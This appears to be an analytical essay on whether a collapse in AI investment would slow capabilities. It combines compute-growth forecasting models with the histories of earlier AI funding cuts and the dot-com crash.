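A test that requires a technical stall may also rule out the periods that gave the term its meaning. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s. But in a sequel for the same magazine, he dates "the real AI winter" from the collapse of the expert-systems bubble and describes it as a two-decade slump.

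Even that winter might fail a strict test of whether the technology stalled. The summary of Haigh's next column, listed on Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, describes a field that became more pluralistic as fading faith in the old approaches made room for new ideas. Frey similarly describes neural networks quietly improving after the bust of the 1980s. It is hard to use that history both as evidence that scarcity helps and as the model of a technical stall.

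A defender of this view could answer that expert systems, the technology people had paid for, did stall, and that the new methods took years to replace them. This is a reasonable way to keep counting the late 1980s as a winter, but it changes the test. A winter would then require only that the dominant approach stop improving, so AI could be in one while researchers elsewhere were making the discoveries that would end it.

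## The view that a deep bust would slow the technology

A third view concerns the effects of a bust rather than the definition of a winter. Its supporters argue that a deep and lasting fall in spending would slow the technology, even if the bust began as a purely financial event. If they are right, the funding test and the joint test would give different results for a few years at most.

### From money to better models

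The argument is that laboratories use the compute they buy both to train models and to run experiments that show which new methods work. Models trained with more compute are generally better. A cut in spending therefore slows progress because the next models get less training than they otherwise would, and researchers find fewer ways to train them better.

Rising budgets have driven most of the growth in training compute so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips roughly account for the difference, since the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. If budgets stayed flat, training compute would grow roughly 1.5-fold a year.

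The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the same danger. If huge investments in data centers fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on better methods. The report also includes an OECD scenario in which progress stalls after 2025, with a large drop in investment as one possible cause. AI systems in that scenario can do tasks that take people hours by 2030 but remain unreliable. On METR's tests, the best systems already complete longer tasks than that, so a stall now would begin from a higher level.

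Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and career choice, published a post about a possible crash in AI shares, and a reader made the case more starkly in the comments. The reader expected a burst bubble to hurt AI far more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and research, which depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. The reader argued that other technologies depend much less on investment, and gave the example of Apple, which in 2017 held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it.

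Todd agreed that a large fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot while it lasted, but thought that share prices could crash without spending falling much, because hyperscalers have steady revenue from other businesses. Todd admitted that this had seemed more plausible when the post first appeared, before companies were borrowing so much to build. Todd also said that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so the effects of cutting spending now might take a couple of years to appear, and by then better models might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that falling investment and weaker progress were less likely to reinforce each other.

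The length of the delay depends on what companies have already bought. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so one started just before a crash might open two years after it. But the chips arrive near the end of construction, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows only one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use. A company in trouble could finish a building and leave it half empty, so the delay would last two years only if owners kept filling the sites they had started.

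### A formula for the slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a given slowdown in compute would matter. They start with two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of current methods:

Y = F(A × C)

A method that makes each unit of compute go twice as far has the same effect as doubling the compute. The other equation describes how quickly methods improve:

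dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That growth can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace, so in the long run

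growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

In other words, methods keep improving at a steady rate only while the compute for experiments keeps growing. The first equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute when methods stay the same. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a laboratory's research compute, then C and E grow as fast as the total, and the two results combine:

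growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly steady rates, which implies that γ was constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat the growth rate of the time horizon as a fixed multiple of the growth rate of research compute. If compute growth halves, so does time-horizon growth.

Their figures are fairly consistent. They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the fixed number about 0.89. On their chart of OpenAI's history, compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate, which would make it about 1.

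They also tested whether γ is constant. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are model families whose members were trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting the log of the time horizon against the log of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

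The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied across models. Correcting for this raised R squared to 0.949. The support is modest because it comes from only two model families, and the team inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A slightly flattening curve fits even better, and it would mean that a slowdown in compute holds back progress more.

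Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, AI systems can do tasks that take a person a month, with 50% success, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

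This forecast concerns a planned slowdown at a growing company, whereas a bust could come sooner and be deeper. The formula also treats compute as the only limit on research, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research themselves. If the formula also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. That difference would disappear if laboratories stopped hiring at the same time.

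Progress has been faster than those dates implied. The old trend put one-month tasks in 2029 and one-week tasks about 14 months earlier, but the best models had reached tasks of roughly a working week by November 2026. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027.

The acceleration also fits the formula poorly. Time horizons now grow about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and 2025, so under the formula research compute should be growing about twice as fast too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and doubling that rate would mean 16-fold growth a year. But in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which with better chips means perhaps 4.5-fold and sixfold growth in compute. METR's change of tasks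 may explain part of the mismatch. Otherwise, something besides compute growth has sped up progress, and the formula shows the direction of a bust's effect more reliably than its exact size.

### What halving the spending would do

Suppose yearly purchases of AI chips, measured in compute, have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and reached 100 units this year. They were 40 units last year, 16 the year before, and so on, so the installed stock is about 167 units. If the trend continued, companies would buy 250 units next year and the stock would grow by 150%.

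Instead, spending halves. Chips now deliver 1.4 times more compute per dollar, so companies buy 100 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 70 units, and the stock grows by 42%. Because growth compounds, the rates to compare are logarithms:

ln(1.42) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.38

If research compute grows in step with the stock, time horizons grow at 38% of their old rate. A doubling time of 7 months becomes about 18 months (7 / 0.38). The same calculation works for other changes in spending.

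| Spending next year | Units bought | Growth of the stock | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues on trend | 250 | 150% | 7 months |
| Stays level | 140 | 84% | 11 months |
| Falls by half | 70 | 42% | 18 months |
| Falls by three quarters | 35 | 21% | 34 months |
| Stops | 0 | 0% | No further growth |

Time horizons grow about 35-fold in three years if they double every 7 months, but only fourfold if they double every 18 months. At the slower rate, systems that began with week-long tasks would reach four-week tasks instead of 35-week ones. That could reasonably count as a capability winter, since the best systems would improve far more slowly than before, although customers would still see better models every year.

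The formula gives the long-run growth rate, so the last row does not show what happens soon after purchases stop. Researchers would still have 167 units and could still run experiments. In the second equation, efficiency would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If λ is 1, a value chosen for illustration, and λ/β is 0.95, the doubling time lengthens to 14 months as soon as training compute stops growing. It reaches about 28 months after one year and 54 months after three. If spending were halved instead, the doubling time would first rise to about 10 months and then gradually approach 18.

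Even without a bust, level spending would also have a surprisingly large effect. The stock of computing power would grow by 84% in the first year, 64% in the second and 55% in the third, when its doubling time would be about 19 months. Growth would keep slowing toward 40% a year, the rate at which chips improve. Deeper cuts would lead to the same eventual rate if spending then stayed level at the lower amount.

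Some slowdown may be hard to avoid even without a bust. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that annual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, they could sustain fourfold growth only if that spending more than doubled every year. A bust would make the slowdown earlier and more abrupt.

Current data support most of the example's inputs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and a headline in its *AI chips* from November 2026 reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. Using that range instead of the example's 1.4 gives a doubling time of 16 to 19 months. But the improvement is uneven. Performance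 per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a bust between two generations of chips would do more damage.

The 7-month doubling time used as an input is outdated. If the starting doubling time is 3.6 months, halving spending would lengthen it to about 9 months, which is not much slower than the trend people considered fast in 2025.

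The example also assumes that no chips leave service. Ordinary retirement would matter little at first, because chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the stock in the example. Real manufacturers keep selling a design for years, so older designs remain a large share of the stock for longer than the example suggests. In Epoch AI's data on Nvidia, older generations take about four years from launch to fall below half of total compute. The bigger danger in a bust is that owners switch off working chips because they can't pay the running costs. If owners switched off a tenth of the stock in the year when spending halved, the doubling time would be 23 months.

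The least secure assumption is that the leading laboratories would keep a constant share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. If other users dropped out, a laboratory with money could rent their chips. If it doubled its share while the world's stock grew by 42%, it would have 2.8 times as much compute as before, more than the old trend would have given it. But a laboratory that relied on investors to pay its rent could lose share instead. Its growth would also slow more than the stock's, since the leading laboratories have been growing faster than the stock. If a laboratory's growth slowed from fourfold to 42%, its compute would double about every 28 months instead of every 7.

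Laboratories can also move chips from other work to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that doing so could let them keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years. This would protect the next model or two but leave less compute for the experiments needed to improve later models. Laboratories may already have moved some of these chips.

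### When the freeze comes

The timing of a bust matters as well as its depth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding. The project defines this milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI.

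One of the model's builders used it to test what would happen if the compute for training and experiments stopped growing. With the settings preferred by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, automated coding arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing. Freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays automated coding to 2039, so progress that would have taken about three years takes twelve. Freezing compute at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031.

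The runs differ because a freeze leaves existing chips in place, so at first a laboratory has almost as much compute as it would have had otherwise. The gap widens every year, so a freeze delays a milestone about a year away much less than a more distant one. The builder estimated that growing compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in useful research effort, and human labor for the rest. Without that growth in compute, improvements in methods slow gradually, to perhaps half their normal pace on average over the first 12 years. The loss of growth in training compute then roughly halves overall progress again.

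The forecasts behind the 2027 run have since changed. Within about three months of publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If automated coding is that close, a freeze in early 2027 would probably delay it by much less than nine years.

Losing chips would slow a company more than a freeze in its compute. In a modified version of the model, a company whose research compute fell to a tenth and stayed there would take about six times as long to reach the next milestone as one whose compute merely stopped growing, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut came two years before automated coding, it would take about five times as long. The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because the company keeps the models it has already trained. Halving the industry's yearly spending would not come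 close to cutting its stock of chips by 90%, but a single laboratory that rented its chips and could not pay might lose that much. The industry as a whole would lose less if a rival took over the chips and hired the researchers.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The technology would slow even if skeptics of this view are right that researchers can improve methods without buying more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls at least about threefold a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the effective compute behind the best models grows 15-fold a year. If training compute stops growing and methods keep improving threefold a year, the growth rate falls to about 40% of what it was, and a 7-month doubling time becomes 17 months.

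Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year for improvements in methods and data, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. The low end of that range would leave a doubling time of 12 months. One participant in the online discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress* similarly argued that a permanent halt to larger training runs would at most roughly double the time needed to reach future milestones.

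The actual slowdown could be worse, because many improvements depend on large amounts of compute. Another participant in that discussion thought large experiments probably help researchers find better methods, so a halt would delay progress further. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab to separate methods that help at any scale from those that help only in large models. On a small language model with 165 million parameters, three techniques that work at any scale together gave the same benefit as 3.5 times more compute. The transformer and other advances that need scale could be equivalent to 10 to 50 times more compute, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to such advances.

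This agrees with experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, those experiments imply that the transformer was worth about 91 times more compute at the scale of its introduction in 2017.

Researchers can also overlook a good idea when they test it at small scale. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory when a model processes text, appeared in 2019. Early tests used mainly small models, for which memory was not a serious constraint, so the technique's value became clear only as models grew. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment now uses dozens or hundreds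 of powerful chips, far more than earlier researchers had.

That reply makes a bust look less damaging, because falling investment wouldn't destroy the chips that laboratories use for such experiments. Researchers could still test ideas at today's scale and would mainly lose the discoveries that need a larger scale. Josephson likewise expects improvements that work at any scale to continue when hardware is limited. The evidence from these studies points more to slower progress, with diminishing gains, than to a sudden halt.

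Better data may also help make up for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples written by other models. They also build practice tasks that models can learn from by trial and error. But laboratories have to pay for much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had yearly revenue of more than $1 billion. A laboratory short of cash would probably cut spending on data as well as compute.

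In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one at lower cost. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. However, distillation mostly transfers abilities that a stronger model already has. After a bust, small, cheap models could keep improving quickly while the best systems, which determine whether there is a capability winter, slowed down.

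### Whether AI could do the research instead

AI systems that do research could replace some of what money buys, and Whitfill and colleagues' formula leaves them out. If a laboratory's models can do coding, experiments and analysis, the laboratory could cut its payroll without doing less research. Better models could then help develop even better ones, even without new investment.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found the evidence mixed. AI agents did better than people on two-hour research engineering tasks, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

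METR's November results show time horizons of about a working week, which suggests that the gap on longer tasks has narrowed a great deal. The models' weakness on tasks that call for judgment could matter more in a bust, because a badly chosen experiment would take scarce compute from a better one.

More coders can't easily make up for missing chips either. In the AI Futures Model, ten times more compute for experiments raises useful research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times more coding labor only doubles it. Even unlimited coding labor raises it at most 15-fold, because compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues also caution that researchers may wait a long time to learn whether a change has really improved a model. Epoch AI's review of progress in methods concludes that limits on compute make a runaway acceleration less likely but don't rule it out.

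AI systems that do research might find it easier to improve data, since building better practice tasks may not require larger training runs. The hardware for running these systems is also improving quickly. According to another Epoch AI headline from November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute. A laboratory with a fixed budget for chips could therefore run many more AI researchers each year. But they would compete for those chips with experiments, training runs and paying customers, and the laboratory would find it hard to turn away paying customers in a bust.

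## What happened to AI research when earlier funding was cut

Earlier funding cuts offer a rough test of whether AI research stops when it loses funding. Funders withdrew from American machine translation after 1966, from parts of British and American AI in the 1970s, and from expert systems in the late 1980s. Research continued each time, though often in other institutions or with different methods, and some subjects were set back a decade or more in the countries that made the cuts.

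### Machine translation after 1966

For about ten years the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid American researchers to work on machine translation, chiefly from Russian into English. In 1964 the agencies' joint committee appointed a panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to judge the results. Its November 1966 report concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any.

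*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reviews the panel's evidence. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to deliver a translation, compared with at least 65 for outside contractors, mainly because people had to correct the system's output and prepare it for use. Human translators were also plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

ALPAC put the decade's spending at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because the larger figure includes linguistics research that had little to do with translation, as well as military grants that were spent partly on computer equipment.

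The report ended most American government funding for about 20 years, but the projects didn't all stop at once. Georgetown University's project, which the panel criticized by name, had received no funding since 1963, and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended before the panel reported. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas group resumed in 1978 with money from Siemens, the German electronics company.

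Progress continued in Europe and Japan. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and went on to develop a forerunner of Systran, a translation system that the European Commission later adopted. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, judged that Systran conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, although it once translated "satellite channel" as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel (*la Manche*). Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the field's wider revival to the 1980s, when researchers introduced new approaches.

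John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who chaired ALPAC, hadn't wanted all such research to end. He urged the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics on a fairly large scale, because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". Small demonstrations had made machine translation methods look better than they were, whereas in recent experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, small tests made the transformer look less valuable than it was. Researchers who can afford only small experiments may therefore pursue the wrong method.

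### Britain after the Lighthill report

The main sponsor of AI in Britain was the Science Research Council, a government body. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of the field, and the Council published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets bigger.

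The Council had reasons for doubt besides slow progress. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that it ordered the review after hearing of quarrels among the senior staff at Edinburgh, Britain's most important center for AI. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the Council was also worried about costs. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, found that the Council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer". The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The Council therefore made the cut partly because of its judgment of the technology and partly to get out of an awkward situation.

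Staff numbers show the damage better than any budget figure. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) calls the years after the report "a lean time" and records that the university's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number exaggerates the loss to research, since several people had moved elsewhere rather than given up research. Michie had a separate unit, Christopher Longuet-Higgins had gone to Sussex, and two others joined Edinburgh's computer scientists in 1979. The department recovered with the Alvey Programme, a government technology initiative that began in 1983, and Howe reports that its staff then grew from 4 to 15.

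The small department still did influential work. In 1977 David Warren and colleagues described a compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and their version of Prolog later influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. MECHO, a program from 1979, solved school mechanics problems written in English. Geoffrey Hinton, who went on to lead the revival of neural networks, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, though he was not a neutral judge. A department of four also could not pursue many ideas at once.

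Britain was also a small part of the field. In a reply printed with the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Michie estimated that the American effort was at least 20 times the British one. On that figure, even a complete shutdown in Britain would have removed less than 5% of the two countries' combined effort.

### The disputed American winter of the 1970s

A cut at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could do far more damage. The agency reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. It chose groups it knew, without formal competition, and did not require particular results. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) likewise attributes most federal support for AI to DARPA and other military bodies.

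In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh stresses this change in the law, while Technology's Stories attributes the cuts to AI pioneers' broken promises. The two explanations are compatible, because a program manager who had to show a military benefit would have found unfulfilled promises harder to defend.

The size of the cuts is uncertain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled talk at DARPA of cutting some $2 million-a-year contracts "to almost nothing". In August 1975 John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, received a message that his latest proposal asked for considerably more than was "budgeted for or available". The message, now in SAILDART, an archive of the laboratory's files, shows that the agency's funding was limited, but not necessarily that it had been cut, since laboratories often ask for more than they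 get.

Haigh's main evidence against a "first AI winter" is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society. SIGART's membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, then grew about 23% a year to reach 3,500 by mid-1978, during what people usually call the worst of the winter. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books rose throughout the decade.

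These figures make it hard to believe that interest in AI collapsed, but they don't measure research funding. Joining a society costs little, and a student or a curious programmer counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Haigh concedes that any slowdown hit the elite laboratories hardest. DARPA had concentrated its money there, so the best-equipped researchers could have lost a great deal while the field's total membership rose. Losses at a single laboratory could be severe, as at Edinburgh, where only four staff remained.

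The 1970s therefore fit the usual definition of a winter only in part, since funding tightened in some important places but interest grew. Slow progress in the decade is also hard to blame on a lack of money, because more funding would not have removed some of the technical obstacles. Haigh notes that researchers were discovering that many central problems in AI were NP-complete or harder, meaning roughly that nobody knew a method that could solve every large case in a reasonable time.

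### The expert-systems bust

By the 1980s AI had many more backers. Haigh's history of the decade, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), describes public programs in America, Britain, Europe and Japan alongside a wave of private investment. The showpiece was XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out the parts needed for each customer's computer. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

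AI research then lost three kinds of support within a few years. One was the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the programming language Lisp, which many AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp for much less, and the Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year. The better hardware that ruined the manufacturers also made AI research cheaper.

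Expert systems themselves lasted longer, but companies that had bought them to save on human experts found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, more than most companies could afford. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also started as a bold academic idea and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Ordinary companies could use databases without building a specialist department, and the firms that sold them thrived. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a Wall Street Journal headline from July 1990 about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry.

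DARPA cut its AI funding more selectively. It had launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for military use once computers improved. At the end of 1987, after disappointing results and wider federal budget cuts, it abandoned the program's main vehicle project and shifted its focus to high-performance computing. Haigh gives no dollar figure for the reduction. Speech recognition had gone well, however, and work DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

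Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Universities kept teaching AI, and Haigh found no sign that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became scarcer, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and recent graduates. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

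This was a winter on any test based on funding and interest, but useful research continued.

### Where the advances came from

AI researchers did some of the most important work of these periods, but much of it came from companies and disciplines that hadn't relied on the shrinking AI budgets.

| Date | Advance | Source | Did it come from the field that lost funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Practical Prolog compiler | Edinburgh | Yes |
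| 1979 | MECHO solves mechanics problems | Edinburgh | Yes |
| 1970s to 1984 | Speech recognition trained on data, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words | IBM | No |
| 1988 | Judea Pearl's book on reasoning with probabilities | Academic AI | Yes |
| Late 1980s | Machine translation based on statistics | IBM | No |
| 1996 | Neural networks read handwritten digits in commercial check-reading machines | Bell Labs and NCR | No |
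| Late 1990s | Usable dictation on home computers | Former IBM and Carnegie Mellon researchers | Partly |

IBM's researchers built a speech recognition system because they wanted a new use for powerful mainframe computers. They trained it on examples instead of writing out rules of language, and IBM did not regard the project as AI. They then applied similar methods to translation, which most American funders had abandoned after the ALPAC report. At Bell Labs, researchers trained neural networks on digits supplied by the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes.

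Pearl's case is different because he was already an established AI researcher. His Bayesian networks represent how strongly one belief supports another and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Expert systems had mostly assigned confidence scores by arbitrary rules. Within a few years, leading researchers from rival schools of AI had adopted probabilistic methods. Prizes and public attention can come decades after an advance. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, from 1995 to 2010, and Pearl won it in 2011 largely for work he had finished by 1988.

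These examples are weaker evidence that scarcity causes discoveries, because Pearl and the Bell Labs team had started their work by the mid-1980s, when money was plentiful. A famous paper on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers, also appeared before the bust, in 1986. In Haigh's account, the winter mainly drew more researchers to existing ideas.

Those ideas also needed better computers. In 1984 IBM's speech system ran overnight on a mainframe to transcribe a single sentence. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could take dictation. Hardware kept improving while spending on AI fell, because businesses and households bought computers for many other reasons. Demand from other buyers would help less today, because AI companies are the main customers for the most advanced AI chips, and a bust would reduce demand for the hardware that researchers need.

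A promising method can also go little used for years. Neural networks attracted a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s, partly because they needed so much data and computing power. Progress continued, but someone watching only the best-known AI products could easily have thought it had stopped.

### More payers, but more expensive research

The sources of money have changed so much that none of these episodes is a close match for a bust today.

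| | 1970s | Late 1980s | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payers | Very few; one agency dominated in each of the US and Britain | Several governments and many companies | A few very large companies, many investors and lenders, and a great many customers |
| Reason for paying | Military needs and scientific promise | Military needs, rivalry with Japan and savings on expert labor | Profit, fear of losing to rivals and the usefulness of current products |
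| Revenue from products | Almost none | Substantial, but from products that were costly to maintain | Large, though most leading laboratories have yet to show lasting profits |
| Cost of leading research | About $2 million a year for a major laboratory contract | From a single workstation to a corporate mainframe | Around $1 billion for the largest training runs |
| Speed of withdrawal | One or two budget rounds, though some projects lasted for years | About a year for Lisp machines, several years for corporate AI groups | Weeks for new investment, longer for data centers already under construction |

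A single public funder can quickly reverse a decision because of one opinion. Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board, compared such boards to juries. Members often had no firm view and were grateful to anyone who did. He thought Lighthill's report had the most influence on people who hadn't read it. Today no single report could end all funding for AI, and customers who find AI useful have a reason to keep paying for it whatever investors think.

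AI had many backers in the 1980s, but most withdrew within a few years of one another because they had bet on the same kind of product. Today's backers have also made similar bets, and many are one another's customers, lenders or shareholders. Having many backers protects research only if some would stay when the others left. Revenue from satisfied customers protects it better, as the survival of the database companies shows.

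The rising cost of research points in the opposite direction. Large computers were expensive even in the 1970s, which Haigh gives as one reason the field depended on the military. But four academics and their students could still do internationally important work, and Pearl could rebuild part of the field's foundations with mathematics and a modest computer. By Kokotajlo's figures, the largest training runs now cost roughly $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the entire decade of American research that ALPAC reviewed cost less than a fifth of that.

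University researchers could still find new methods after a bust, as they did in the 1980s, and they could study or adapt models that companies had already released. But they could not train new models at the largest scale, so the best systems might stop improving even while research flourished.

In the earlier winters, rich companies such as IBM and Bell Labs' parent, AT&T, could support long-term research with profits from computers and telephones, and they depended little on the expert-systems boom. Today's hyperscalers could also support such research, but they are among the biggest spenders in the present boom and would have their own losses in a bust.

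## What private investment busts did to the technologies they had financed

Unlike the earlier AI winters, which began mostly with governments, a bust today would begin with private investors. People who expect AI to do well despite a bust usually cite the dot-com crash. According to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, that crash wiped out Pets.com and many day traders, and the internet flourished only afterward. The article also quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who expects society to benefit from AI's inventions once the winners emerge. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value in the crash.

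### The internet after 2000

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and didn't pass that level again until 2015. Investment fell along with share prices, but internet use kept growing throughout.

| Measure | Near the peak | After the crash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,049 (March 2000) | 1,114 (October 2002) | Down 78% |
| US venture capital invested in a year | About $105 billion (2000) | About $20 billion (2002) | Down about 80% |
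| US telecom companies' capital expenditure | About $120 billion (2000) | About $60 billion (2003) | Down about half |
| Monthly traffic on US internet backbones | 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes (December 2000) | 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes (December 2002) | About four times higher |
| Internet users worldwide | About 400 million (2000) | About 650 million (2002) | Up about 60% |
| High-speed internet lines in the US | About 7 million (end of 2000) | About 20 million (end of 2002) | Nearly three times higher |

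Internet traffic doubled each year from 1997 to 2000 and kept doubling in 2001 and 2002, despite the crash.

In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) attributed the telecom part of the bust, which was still going on, to investors' realization that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand, even though demand was growing very fast. Many people in the industry believed that traffic was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year, as it briefly had in 1995 and 1996. Traffic was about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so six years of such growth would have brought it to about 270 million terabytes a month, roughly ten thousand times the real figure.

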